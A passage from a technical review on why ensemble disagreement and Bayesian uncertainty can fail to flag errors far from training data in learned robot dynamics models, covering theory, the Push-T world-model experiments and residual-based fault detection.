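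Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that, for infinitely wide networks of a common type, some training sets make the average prediction grow without limit, while adding a single layer normalisation keeps it bounded for every training set. They suggest that this is compatible with the drift because their proof of unlimited growth uses training inputs that all point in broadly similar directions. Such a training set is unlikely in very high dimensions, where most inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another.

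In one of their tests, networks trained on small proteins predicted a structural measurement for larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variation, compared with 31% for the standard network, although both kinds did about equally well on small proteins. All the networks still made larger errors on larger proteins. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded prediction isn't always better. When they trained networks on a straight line, the normalised networks' predictions soon flattened out, while the standard network's continued the line. For the cart with constant friction, normalisation could therefore turn a correct prediction at high speed into a wrong one.

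### Physical states with limits

A real cart has a top speed, and a robot's joints have a limited range of motion. The classifier theorem guarantees nothing within such limits. For example, if the score gap grows by 0.5 per unit of distance and no state lies further out than 2 units, the confidence never exceeds 0.73. The size of the effect in practice depends on the slope of the gap and the size of the physical range, and the theorem specifies neither.

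Keeping inputs within their permitted range doesn't rule out false certainty either. Most of the scaled noise images had pixel values outside that range, so Hein and colleagues moved the values back into it and tested the images again. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images, depending on the training data, still received a confidence above 95%.

For regression, straight-line extrapolation starts close enough to the training data to matter at ordinary speeds. Whether a dynamics model behaves this way probably depends on its input. A model that receives a few unnormalised positions and velocities resembles the networks that Xu and colleagues studied, which continue a line. One that receives camera images is closer to those of Kang and colleagues, which drift towards an average. Neither group tested learned variances on robot states, so the high rank correlations between learned variance and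 error in simulated rollouts remain the more direct evidence for moderate distances.

Physical limits do not apply to the states a model predicts. If a model wrongly predicts that each velocity is 1.1 times the previous one, the predicted velocity after a rollout of 50 steps is about 117 times the original. Nothing in the network prevents this prediction, even though no real motor could produce that velocity. A rollout can therefore reach the distances from the training data that the proofs describe, even when the real system cannot.

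## When separately trained models agree far from the data

A ReLU network's predictions can continue in a straight line far beyond its training data, and its learned variance may not rise when that line is wrong. Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal the error, because the members may extrapolate in different directions. Whether they do depends on what makes them differ, which in most ensembles is mainly their random starting weights.

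### A linear example

Suppose a model predicts a cart's change in velocity from the motor's force, x₁, and the slope of the track, x₂:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

All the recordings come from a level track, with forces between −1 and 1, so every training input has the form (x₁, 0). The measurements contain no noise, and the change in velocity is always 2x₁. Each member starts from random weights, and gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the prediction error times the matching input. Training brings w₁ to 2 in every member, but w₂ stays at its random starting value because x₂ is zero in every recording.

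Three members that start with w₂ at −0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 then make these predictions:

| Input (force, slope) | Distance from the data | Predictions | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.37 |
| (1000, 0) | 999 | 2000, 2000, 2000 | 0 |
| (1000, 1) | about 999 | 1999.5, 2000.1, 2000.4 | 0.37 |

The members disagree about the effect of slope, which the data don't cover, but agree about the effect of force at any distance from the data. If the change in velocity is 2x₁ for every force, their agreement at (1000, 0) is justified. But suppose the motor has a limit, and any force above 1 changes the velocity by 2. The recordings and the trained members would be the same as in the first case. The members would all still predict 2000 at (1000, 0), where the true answer is 2, so each would be wrong by 1998 with no disagreement between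 them.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the general formula. It holds for a linear model with more weights than training examples, noise-free data, and starting weights drawn independently with variance α²:

ensemble variance at x = α² ‖x⊥‖²

Here x⊥ is the untested part of the input, at right angles to every training input. In the cart example it is (0, x₂). A single recording at (1, 0) meets the theorem's conditions, and more recordings on the same axis change nothing because they add no new direction. Young checked the formula on a model with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 members, and found a median relative error of 1.9% over starting scales from about 0.03 to 10.

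An exact Bayesian calculation gives nearly the same expression. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive, and updates it to a posterior. If the prior gives each true weight a variance of τ², the posterior variance of the prediction is

exact variance at x = τ² ‖x⊥‖²

The ensemble's variance is therefore off by a factor of (α/τ)². With α = 0.1 and τ = 1, it is 100 times too small. Engineers usually choose α to make training work well, not to reflect what they know about carts. Young concludes that disagreement tracks the training procedure instead of epistemic uncertainty. In this setting, however, the two formulas rank all inputs in the same order, so the ensemble's variance is miscalibrated but its ranking is correct. The exact Bayesian variance at (1000, 0) is also zero.

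Small changes to the training can affect how much the members disagree. If the recordings are noisy and each member trains on its own resample, as in the ensembles of Chua and colleagues, the members end up with slightly different values of w₁. A standard deviation of 0.01 in w₁ becomes 10 in the predictions at a force of 1000, so disagreement grows with distance, though it is still about 200 times smaller than the error with the limited motor. Weight decay, a common addition that pulls every weight towards zero, instead reduces disagreement. Given enough training, it brings w₂ to zero in every member, which also removes the disagreement about slope.

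### Agreement on a hedged answer

The linear formula applies when many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. Young's other theorem covers training with a single best answer, and makes three assumptions:

1. The network can represent the ideal prediction, and no other prediction achieves as low an average loss.
2. With enough training, every member approaches that prediction, whatever its starting weights.
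3. The measure of disagreement is bounded, changes continuously with the members' predictions, and is zero when they are identical.

Disagreement then shrinks to zero as training continues. The true epistemic uncertainty depends only on the problem, so it stays where it was.

The theorem describes networks that learn across many tasks and receive the data of each new task as input. Suppose half of a manufacturer's carts have brakes that fail at high speed. A network learns from many carts to predict, from a cart's low-speed log, whether it will stop in a high-speed test. The log contains no clue, so every well-trained network makes the best available prediction, 50%. The uncertainty is epistemic, since one high-speed test of the cart would remove it, but separately trained networks don't disagree.

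Young tested a similar problem in which a hidden yes-or-no factor determined the outcome with 90% reliability. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats, on a scale where a fair coin toss has 0.693. In ensembles of eight small networks, disagreement fell from 0.231 after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000.

These networks are not overconfident, because a prediction of 50% expresses maximum uncertainty. Only the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is wrong. If a dynamics ensemble behaved the same way, its models would have a large learned variance but would not disagree. The ensemble standard deviation would flag the input, but the largest pairwise difference would not.

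Young expects practical ensembles, with limited training and tuned starting weights, to behave somewhere between the cases the two theorems describe. Most dynamics models are nonlinear networks trained on a single dataset. Neither theorem gives the amount of disagreement among the members of such an ensemble, so it has to be measured in experiments.

Rocha and colleagues trained six networks on the function sin(x² + y²), using points between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, and tested them at distances up to 4. The function stays between −1 and 1, yet the ensemble's error was above 4. Unlike in the linear example, the networks did disagree, but by less than a quarter of that error. On another function, 1/r², where r is distance from the origin, the error at distances outside the training data was 2.42, and disagreement was only 9% of it. Rocha and colleagues attribute the low disagreement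 to the ReLU networks all continuing in a straight line in the same direction.

They also report that disagreement ranks the distant points backwards, because the ensemble disagreed more about the points that the training data could settle. Since the sine function repeats, a model that had found the exact formula could work out 56.3% of the distant points from the training data. These answerable points were farther from the data on average than the others (1.16 against 0.82). But the networks had not found the formula, and their error was slightly higher on the answerable points (4.43 against 4.21). Disagreement was therefore a misleading guide to what the data could settle, but not a backwards guide to the networks' errors.

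Disagreement can also fail to rank predictions by their error. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a test of five training runs of one latent world model, a dynamics model that predicts in a learned feature space. In situations typical of the task policy, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the error in the predicted features. In situations typical of random behaviour, the correlation was 0.027. Moving either the starting situation or the actions away from the familiar ones weakened the correlation. Rescaling the disagreement can't repair this because it doesn't change the ranking.

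### Exact Bayesian answers and their priors

A defender of ensembles could reply that they only approximate Bayesian inference, using less computation. Five networks may happen to agree, but a full posterior includes every setting of the weights compatible with the data, so it should include some that disagree.

Standard ensembles are a loose substitute for a Bayesian posterior. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) modifies the members so that together they approximate a posterior's predictions. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, analyzed unmodified ensembles in a simplified case, networks with random early layers in which only the last layer learns. If the network has more features than training examples, the variance among members equals the expected squared difference between one member's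 prediction and an infinitely wide network's. Agreement then means that a bigger network would give the same answer, which may be right or wrong. The variance matches that of a Bayesian model only if the random features are also assumed to follow a normal distribution.

A full posterior doesn't always do better. In the linear example, a full posterior is certain at (1000, 0). D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, give a simpler case, a model that allows only two hypotheses, g and h, which make different predictions at every input. Once the data rule out h, the posterior is certain of g everywhere, including at inputs nobody has observed. This posterior is exact, and it is certain because the model allows only two hypotheses.

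The prior therefore determines how uncertainty behaves away from the data. A Gaussian process makes this easy to see. It specifies directly how strongly the values of a function at two inputs vary together, through a formula known as a kernel. The most common kernel, the RBF, depends only on distance:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²)

where l sets how quickly the link fades. With l = 1, a prior variance of 1 and a single noise-free training example, the variance at distance r from that example is 1 − exp(−r²). It is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1, and 0.9999 at 3. Each training example lowers the variance around itself, and far from all of them the variance returns to its prior level.

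An infinitely wide neural network with a suitable prior on its weights is a Gaussian process, so D'Angelo and Henning could calculate its posterior exactly. With ReLU units, the prior variance differs between inputs, and they found no clear relation between the kernel and distance. Nothing therefore guarantees high variance far from the data. They also sampled the posteriors of networks of ordinary width with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method, and found similar patterns of uncertainty.

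In a test on images, they trained the infinitely wide network to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. Its uncertainty was much higher for one ordinary digit than for one picture of clothing. They had chosen the digit with the highest uncertainty and the picture with the lowest, so the comparison shows that such reversals occur but not how common they are.

The Gaussian process with the RBF kernel can also misestimate its error, because it assumes that values far from the data follow its prior, just as the linear ensemble assumes that the straight line continues. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the force is 1000. If the motor has a limit, the true change in velocity is 2, which is only two standard deviations from the prediction. If the change really is 2x₁, the true answer is 2000, so the Gaussian process is wrong by 2000 standard deviations, while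 the linear ensemble is exactly right.

D'Angelo and Henning draw a similar lesson from periodic data. A periodic kernel had a mean squared error of 0.014 on held-out points, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel, although both figures varied considerably. But the periodic kernel's uncertainty stayed low outside the data, so it was useless for detecting distant inputs. D'Angelo and Henning see a trade-off, because prior knowledge that helps a model generalise also removes hypotheses whose predictions would have disagreed.

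### More data of the same kind

Researchers often test a measure of epistemic uncertainty by checking that it falls as the dataset grows. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to using such a measure to detect unfamiliar inputs. They argue that with unlimited data from one source, the posterior settles on a single set of weights and epistemic uncertainty disappears, even though inputs from other sources still exist.

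They illustrated this with image features from a network trained earlier on a large collection of photographs. They fitted a Bayesian last layer on these features to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images of these classes, the posterior narrowed and the model became worse at detecting images of anything else. Its performance approached that of a model with no epistemic uncertainty.

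In the cart example with noisy recordings, a hundred times as much data from the level track makes the uncertainty in w₁ about ten times smaller. The predicted uncertainty at a force of 1000 shrinks by the same factor, while the error with the limited motor stays near 1998.

This shrinkage depends on the type of model. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared two approximations to a Gaussian process on data with a gap in the middle. One of them, SNGP, replaces the kernel with a fixed number of random features. Its uncertainty in the gap was wide with 1,000 training points, but with a million it was as narrow as in the regions with data. The other keeps the original kernel and summarises the data with a few representative points. Its uncertainty in the gap was about the same for both sizes of dataset.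 Enough data will eventually determine a fixed number of weights, even if all the data come from one region, but with a distance-based kernel the data have almost no effect on the uncertainty at remote inputs.

Young's results support this. If a hidden factor matters only outside the data, as with the faulty brakes, more data from the familiar region can't reduce the true uncertainty about that factor and usually increases it slightly. In one Gaussian process example, the uncertainty rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the training set grew from 2 to 32 examples. An ensemble whose disagreement falls as those examples are added is moving away from the correct value. A few examples from the other region do help, but if only one in 10,000 recordings comes from there, a dataset of 1,000 will probably contain none.

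### Feature collapse

Separately trained models can disagree about an unusual input only if their features preserve the information that makes it unusual. A neural network's early layers turn the input into features, and its last layers compute the prediction from them. In feature collapse, a distant input gets nearly the same features as a training input, so the prediction, the learned variance and any distance measured between features are nearly the same for both.

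Van Amersfoort and colleagues explain how training can cause this in deep kernel learning, which applies a Gaussian process to a network's features. The training loss includes the logarithm of the determinant of the kernel matrix, which contains the kernel value for every pair of training inputs. For two inputs with kernel value k, and ignoring noise, the determinant is 1 − k², so it falls from 0.75 at k = 0.5 to about 0.02 at k = 0.99. Moving the features closer together therefore raises k and lowers the loss. In an example with two clusters of points on a plane, the network mapped the whole plane onto a line, and a point from an unrelated area ended up in the same place as one of the clusters.

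They also tested whether such models could distinguish photographs of objects like those in the training data from photographs of house numbers. One method had an AUC of 0.498, no better than chance, although it classified 93.6% of ordinary test images correctly. Requiring the network to roughly preserve distances between inputs raised the AUC to 0.959. A second method improved from 0.876 to 0.958. The networks with and without the requirement also had different architectures, so the requirement may not account for the whole improvement.

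Ordinary dynamics models don't have this determinant in their loss, but they can lose information simply because the training task doesn't need it. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. The task hadn't required features that separate dogs from cats, and the distance between features detected the dogs with an AUC of only 0.537. Larger models lose less, but even with a very large network trained on internet images, a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUC on a difficult test. A more complex classifier might have found information that the linear one missed.

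Suppose a camera films the cart, and oil makes the track slightly shinier. If an encoder (the part of the network that produces the features) is trained only on dry runs, nothing in its training requires it to represent the shine. If all the members share that encoder, as in the robot model that Khan and Šiljak studied, they receive the same input for an oiled track as for a dry one, and adding members can't make them disagree about the difference. Members with separate encoders are more likely to disagree, because one encoder may keep the shine by accident. But they all train on the same task, which pushes every encoder to discard it.

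### Near-identical members in graph networks

The clearest recent case of ensemble members agreeing too much comes from graph neural networks, which make predictions for connected items such as road sensors or atoms. Each layer updates an item by mixing in information from its neighbours. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested ensembles of five such networks on eight datasets.

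One task was to estimate traffic speeds across a road network from measurements at some locations. Methods were scored by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives the true values a higher probability. The ensemble scored 2.39, hardly better than a single neural network's 2.51. A baseline that predicted the same mean and variance at every location scored better, at 1.37, even though its speed estimates were less accurate than the ensemble's. The ensemble's uncertainty was low nearly everywhere, including far from the measured locations. A Gaussian process built on the road network, whose uncertainty rose away from the measurements, scored 0.98.

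The ensembles beat the baseline on the other datasets but improved little on a single network. On the main classification tasks, they raised the probability of the correct answers by less than 1%, compared with about 20% in well-known image experiments. Under covariate shift on two datasets, the gain was below 3%. Vieira and colleagues also averaged the members' weights into a single network, which generally performed worse than one member. The members had therefore reached different weights that computed almost the same function.

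They explain the agreement with a proof. Take one member's deviation from the ensemble average at every location. If all the members fit the measurements exactly, the deviation is zero at each measured location. Mixing neighbours also makes predictions change little from one location to the next, so the deviation can't grow quickly. They measure this smoothness by an energy, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring predictions. Let ρ be a limit on the members' average energy and E_min the least energy that any fit to the measurements requires. Then

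total variance among members ≤ (ρ − E_min) / λ

where λ is small if some locations have poor connections to the measured ones. The same reasoning limits the variance at a location m links from the nearest measurement to m times ρ − E_min. Disagreement can therefore rise with distance along the network, but only within a limit set by smoothness, and the actual errors don't enter the formula.

This explanation is incomplete, because a Bayesian version of the same type of network scored 1.32 on the traffic task, slightly better than the baseline. Mixing neighbours therefore doesn't rule out useful uncertainty. The ensemble's largest gain, about 14%, came on a dataset where neighbours tend to differ from each other. This fits the proof, since smooth predictions would be wrong there. In a small demonstration, ordinary networks without neighbour mixing disagreed between the training points. Most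 robot models in this literature are ordinary networks like these, so the result may not apply to them.

Results from medical imaging are more favourable. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 combinations of methods for outlining tumours and other structures in scans and photographs of the eye. Ensembles were the best at detecting images that had been blurred or otherwise altered, or that came from a different camera. Yet the paper also describes ensemble members that mostly make the same average prediction, with epistemic uncertainty far smaller than aleatoric. Even small disagreement can separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones if it is larger for the unfamiliar ones.

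### Conditions for agreement

Each condition below can make an ensemble's members agree far from the data, even if their shared prediction is wrong. The conditions can also occur together.

| Condition | Evidence | Scope of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The input goes further in directions the data already tested, and all members extrapolate in the same way | Proof by Young; experiments by Rocha and colleagues | No disagreement in noise-free linear models; too little in small ReLU networks |
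| Training has one best answer, which is a hedge | Proof and experiment by Young | Networks trained across many tasks; total uncertainty can still be correct |
| The prior excludes the hypotheses that would disagree | Exact calculations by D'Angelo and Henning | Full Bayesian inference, mostly on small problems |
| Plentiful data from one region fix a limited number of weights | Experiments by Li and colleagues and van Amersfoort and colleagues | Bayesian last layers and Gaussian processes with a fixed number of features |
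| The features of a distant input match those of a familiar one | Experiments by van Amersfoort and colleagues and Li and colleagues | Mostly image classifiers; agreement is unavoidable if members share an encoder |
| The architecture forces smooth predictions between known points | Proof and experiments by Vieira and colleagues | Graph networks that mix information between neighbours |

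## Experiments that change the physics or the image

The experiments described so far varied the inputs but not the rule that determines the outcome from the input. A change in that rule, such as oil on the cart's track, can affect a model's uncertainty only if the input contains some sign of it, for example in recent camera frames. Khan and Šiljak tested whether ensemble disagreement responds to such signs when the physics changes, and whether it responds to a change in the image that has no physical effect.

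### A frozen encoder and three predictors

Their model follows the design of *DINO-WM* (2024), a latent world model that plans from camera images. DINOv2, an encoder already trained on other images, divides each frame into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers, called features. The encoder's weights are frozen while a second network, the predictor, learns the dynamics. The predictor takes the features of the last three frames, the robot's position and velocity, and an action, and outputs the features of the next frame. A planner then searches for the actions whose predicted features are closest to those of a goal image.

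The predictor gives a single answer with no variance, so Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors of the same design, each on its own resample of 4,000 recorded episodes. They measured uncertainty by how much the predicted features differed across the three.

The task is Push-T, in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block around a flat surface. The image is 512 pixels wide, and the block is 120 pixels wide. The predictors receive the pusher's velocity as a number but must infer the block's position and motion from the images.

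Khan and Šiljak trained a probe, a small network that converts features into the block's position, because an error in feature space doesn't measure how far the block is from its predicted position. They trained the probe on the simulator's records of the block's true position, and it was accurate to 2.7 pixels on held-out data. The physical error of a prediction is the distance between the block's true position and the position the probe computes from the predicted features.

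For each condition, they ran 200 pairs of rollouts. Both rollouts in a pair had the same starting state and actions, but in one of them something changed partway through. The ensemble predicted one step ahead from the three latest real frames, a mode they call monitoring. A planner instead starts from a real frame and predicts many steps ahead, so a later change to the floor never enters the model's input and doesn't affect the predictions or the disagreement.

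### Slippery floors, shoves and lighting

The table gives each quantity as a ratio to the same rollout without the change, averaged over the pairs.

| Change | Physical error | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, on which the block slides on after a push | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| Friction between pusher and block switched from 0 to 2 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Unannounced shove of 80 pixels, at the step when it happens | 11.2 | 1.00 |
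| Different lighting | 1.04 | 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, the error nearly triples while disagreement falls by about a quarter. The lighting change raises disagreement more than any of the physical changes do, even though it doesn't affect the simulated physics. The 1.04 comes from the probe's errors on the relit images. A fifth condition, a sluggish arm, changes neither error nor disagreement.

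Disagreement failed as an alarm on the slippery floor, where a threshold that flags 5% of unchanged rollouts flagged only 2%. Two steps after the shove, when the displaced block was visible in the input, the same threshold flagged 3% of rollouts, and disagreement was 0.74 times its usual level.

The shove experiment is weaker evidence than the slippery-floor experiment. No score computed in advance could reflect the shove when it happens, because the last input frame comes before it. Two steps later, the block may have come to rest in its new position, where the model could well predict it accurately, so low disagreement then isn't necessarily a mistake.

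The amount of movement could also distort these ratios. Disagreement normally rises with the distance the block moves in a step (rank correlation 0.57), and each change to the physics also changes that distance. Movement explains most of the result of another test, in which Khan and Šiljak set the friction to different values for whole rollouts. At the highest friction, disagreement fell to 0.82 times its baseline, but only to 0.93 times among steps with similar movement. They don't count this test as evidence. On the slippery floor, the block moves almost twice as far as usual, which should have raised disagreement. When they sorted the steps into five groups by distance moved, disagreement fell in every group, to between 0.55 and 0.86 times its normal level.

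The probe is less accurate in these live simulations. Its typical error is 4.8 pixels even on real frames, compared with a typical prediction error of 7.9 pixels. Khan and Šiljak checked whether the probe's error could have produced the result by comparing each prediction with the probe's reading of the frame that actually followed, so that any shared bias cancels. With this comparison, the error ratio on the slippery floor rose from 2.79 to 3.04.

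### Whether the evidence reaches the prediction

Khan and Šiljak tested whether the ensemble missed the slippery floor because the frozen features contain no trace of it. They trained a small classifier on these features to tell three-frame windows recorded after the change from windows of the same rollout without it. Its AUC was 0.77 for the slippery floor, so the features that the predictors received contained a good deal of evidence of the change. The AUC was 1.00 for the lighting, but only 0.60 for the friction switch and 0.62 for the sluggish arm, compared with 0.88 from the raw pixels, so the encoder had lost much of the evidence in those two cases.

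The figure of 0.77 may be somewhat too high, because the block ends up in different places after the floor changes, and the classifier could have learned to recognise those places instead of the sliding. Khan and Šiljak acknowledge this and suggest a control that holds the block's path fixed.

They then replaced the two earlier frames in the predictor's history with copies of the current frame, which removed all trace of movement. The current frame and the action stayed real. On the slippery floor the block typically travels 46 pixels across the three frames, so a predictor that used this motion should have become much less accurate without it. The prediction error in feature space changed by a factor of 0.975 for the original DINO-WM predictor and between 1.017 and 1.028 for the three new ones.

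Replacing the earlier frames with frames from another rollout had a much larger effect, multiplying the error by 1.06 to 1.65 and disagreement by 1.24 to 1.28. The predictors therefore use the earlier frames mainly for their content, and hardly at all for how the block moved between them.

Khan and Šiljak attribute this to the training data. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher is touching it, so the current frame and the action almost determine what happens next. Friction also never varied. A predictor could fit the data well without learning to measure the block's speed.

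This probably also explains why disagreement fell instead of staying level. In a single frame, a block sliding away from the pusher looks like a block at rest. In the training data, a block that looks like this always stays where it is, so the next frame is easy to predict. The three predictors can therefore all predict, with little disagreement, that the block will not move when it is still sliding.

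### More members, or members that use the motion

A common remedy for an overconfident ensemble is to make its members more varied, for example with different starting weights or randomised priors. This helps if the members receive the evidence as input but extrapolate from it too similarly. Here, the evidence may be missing from the input. Suppose each member's prediction depends only on the current frame and the action. If a sliding block and a resting block produce the same frame, each member makes the same prediction for both under the same action, so the ensemble's disagreement is also the same for both. Adding members or varying their starting weights can't make the disagreement distinguish the two cases, just as it can't when a shared encoder discards the evidence.

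The argument holds only if the new members also leave out the motion. A member trained on floors with different friction would predict better if it measured how far the block slides. Khan and Šiljak expect such training to fix this failure, but they point out that representing anything else that stayed constant in the data wouldn't improve a predictor's training performance, and the next change may involve one of those things. They haven't yet tested either remedy.

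Experiments with hidden physical properties support the idea that training determines which evidence a model uses. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot finger pushing objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. They used R² to measure how well a linear formula could recover each quantity from a trained model's internal state. An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, and guessing the average scores about 0. A model that received touch readings but wasn't trained to predict them had an R² of −0.01 for stiffness. A model trained to predict touch without receiving it as input reached 0.43.

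How far ahead the models were trained to predict also mattered. In one comparison, the R² for the object's velocity was 0.30 for models trained to predict only the next step, and 0.64 for models trained to also predict 4 and 16 steps ahead. DINO-WM's predictor is trained to predict the next step, which may be another reason it doesn't learn the block's motion.

*IMPULSE* (Jin and Chou, 2026) showed that a predictor built on frozen features can use such evidence when given it in a suitable form. The T-shaped blocks in the study look the same but differ in friction, bounciness and how hard they are to rotate, so a single frame isn't enough to tell them apart. Before each forecast, the system gave the block three short test pushes and passed a summary of its responses to the predictor. On 512 new blocks, this reduced the error of one-second forecasts by 11.6 to 12.8%. The training blocks varied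 in their physics, unlike those in Push-T. Neither study measured ensemble disagreement, so we don't know whether a predictor that identifies the physics would also become uncertain when the physics is new to it.

### The apparent conflict with the simulator measurements

Lu and colleagues found that uncertainty follows dynamics error more closely than input distance, whereas Khan and Šiljak found that on the slippery floor it moved in the opposite direction to the error. The two studies made different comparisons. Lu and colleagues varied the input x but kept the true rule f fixed, and their uncertainty scores were high where the model f̂ fits f badly. Khan and Šiljak replaced f with a different rule, f′. The error at x then becomes the gap between f̂(x) and f′(x), but the uncertainty calculation does not use f′. If Lu and colleagues had reduced gravity in their simulator, the uncertainty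 for any given state and action would have stayed the same.

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a study of models that rank shares, proves a general version of this. If a change affects only the rule and not the distribution of inputs, any score computed from the inputs has the same distribution before and after. A detector based on such a score can do no better than chance, so detecting the change requires observed outcomes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this in a test of monitoring software, where changing only the rule moved none of the input-based measures.

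The theorem fully covers planning from a single frame, but not monitoring. Once the block has slid, later frames show where it went, so the change in dynamics also changes the inputs. Otherwise the classifier, which reached an AUC of 0.77, could not have done better than chance (0.5). Khan and Šiljak class the slippery floor as changed dynamics and conclude that disagreement is the wrong kind of tool for detecting it. For monitoring, however, their own experiments suggest a narrower reason for the failure: these predictors make almost no use of the frames' evidence about motion.

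When the physics matched training, disagreement tended to be higher where error was larger. Across 9,400 one-step predictions, its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56, and its AUC for detecting the worst quarter of predictions was 0.80. The correlation was still 0.41 after controlling for how far the block moved. The 0.56 correlation is just below the range that Lu and colleagues found for the largest pairwise difference, their most similar score, so the two studies roughly agree where their conditions are similar.

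Disagreement ranks the errors less well as the model predicts further ahead. The correlation fell from 0.56 at the first step to 0.22 by the fifteenth, and the AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.62. Starting from three real frames instead of one made no difference. Disagreement and error both kept growing over 50 steps, so pooling all the steps inflates the correlation. The number of steps taken ranked the errors just as well as disagreement did.

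These experiments do not establish that disagreement measures distance from the training data instead, partly because Khan and Šiljak did not measure that distance. They also gave the predictors unusual sequences of actions, which are part of the input. By the tenth imagined step, physical error was 2.6 times as large as for ordinary actions, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as large. By the fiftieth step, disagreement was lower than for ordinary actions. Disagreement responded to unfamiliar lighting and mismatched frames, but only weakly to unfamiliar actions.

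### One encoder, one task and a second test

The three predictors were trained for about 5% as many optimisation steps as the original DINO-WM predictor, and their errors in feature space were more than twice as large. Better training would probably change the overall level of disagreement and therefore the alarm rates. The ratios should be less sensitive to training, because each compares an ensemble with itself, and every pair of members gave a similar result. The original predictor didn't use the block's motion either, so weak training can't explain why these three didn't. But these results all come from one task, one encoder and a simulator without randomness.

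Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, report a similar failure in a model whose encoder was not frozen. They simulated a car that must avoid obstacles and added a slippery zone where it travels 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The ensemble's disagreement didn't noticeably change when the car entered the zone and stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed. Maps of the disagreement over the car's positions and headings showed no difference between inside and outside the zone. The crash is a single illustrated run, but the maps cover a much wider range of situations.

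The ensemble score in that test comes from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), which describes a safety filter that overrides the robot's planned action if the ensemble's disagreement about the next state is too high or if the predicted state looks dangerous. In the slippery zone, the filter failed to intervene in time.

The filter did better in a test on a real robot arm carrying a tomato in a dustpan. It prevented most of the failures in which a sudden jerk would have thrown the tomato out, because the jerk is an unusual action and actions are part of the model's input. In a simulated task with a more complex scene, however, disagreement crossed the threshold so often that the robot frequently stalled without finishing.

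### Comparing predictions with what happened

A robot can also wait for the next frame and measure the residual, which is the difference between the predicted and observed features. In Khan and Šiljak's experiments, the residual rose to 2.08 times its normal size on the slippery floor, 1.30 times after the friction switch and 5.08 times at the moment of the shove, when it flagged 85% of rollouts. Unlike disagreement, the residual is calculated from the true outcome, so it can respond to a change in the rule.

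The residual exists only after the robot has acted, so a planner can't use it to compare actions it is still considering. At best, the residual can make the robot more careful about the next step. Cao and Bansal's filter does this by using recent residuals to set a radius around the next predicted state, then judging the planned action by the most dangerous state within that radius. In the slippery zone, the residual rose sharply, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle. Cao and Bansal note that the method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) uses prediction error for a different purpose, discarding old training data once the error indicates that the dynamics have changed.

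*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared prediction error with ensemble disagreement as ways to detect faults introduced during a simulated moon lander's flight. Each detector was scored by how well it separated faulty runs from normal ones at the same time step. A detector based on prediction error had an AUC of 0.927 when every movement became larger than it should be, and 0.869 when that change came on gradually, but only 0.636 when the fault affected the main engine alone. Its average over all nine kinds of fault was 0.874, compared with 0.720 for ensemble disagreement. Five of the nine corrupt the recorded observations and leave the physics unchanged, so the gap for physical faults alone could be larger or smaller than these averages suggest.

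Despite its good ranking, the prediction-error detector was slow to raise an alarm. For the sudden change in movement, it took an average of 297 steps out of a possible 334. Mittag and colleagues had set its threshold at the largest error seen in normal validation flights, and few faulty steps exceeded it. A lower threshold would have raised the alarm sooner but also caused more false alarms.

Some changes barely affect the size of the residual. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) reports that a few changes to the environment were indistinguishable from noise in the average error, although they were often visible in individual parts of the state. The residual also didn't respond to the sluggish arm in Push-T. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an arm that moves less than commanded also changes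 the scene less, which makes the next frame easier to predict and can cancel the extra error from the fault.

Summing the residual over all features also hides small, consistent errors in noise. If each of 100 features has random errors with a standard deviation of 1, a fault that adds 2 to one feature shifts that feature's error by two standard deviations. But it raises the sum of squared errors only from about 100 to 104, and that sum already varies from step to step with a standard deviation of about 14.

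Li, Yang and colleagues use the world model to find out where to look. They calculate how the predicted features would move if the robot's commands were slightly rotated, stretched or shrunk, and measure only the part of the residual that lies in those directions. For a small fault δ, the residual is approximately

r ≈ Jδ + ε

where J holds the calculated directions and ε is the model's ordinary error. This gives an estimate of the fault as well as an alarm, so the planner can adjust its commands to compensate.

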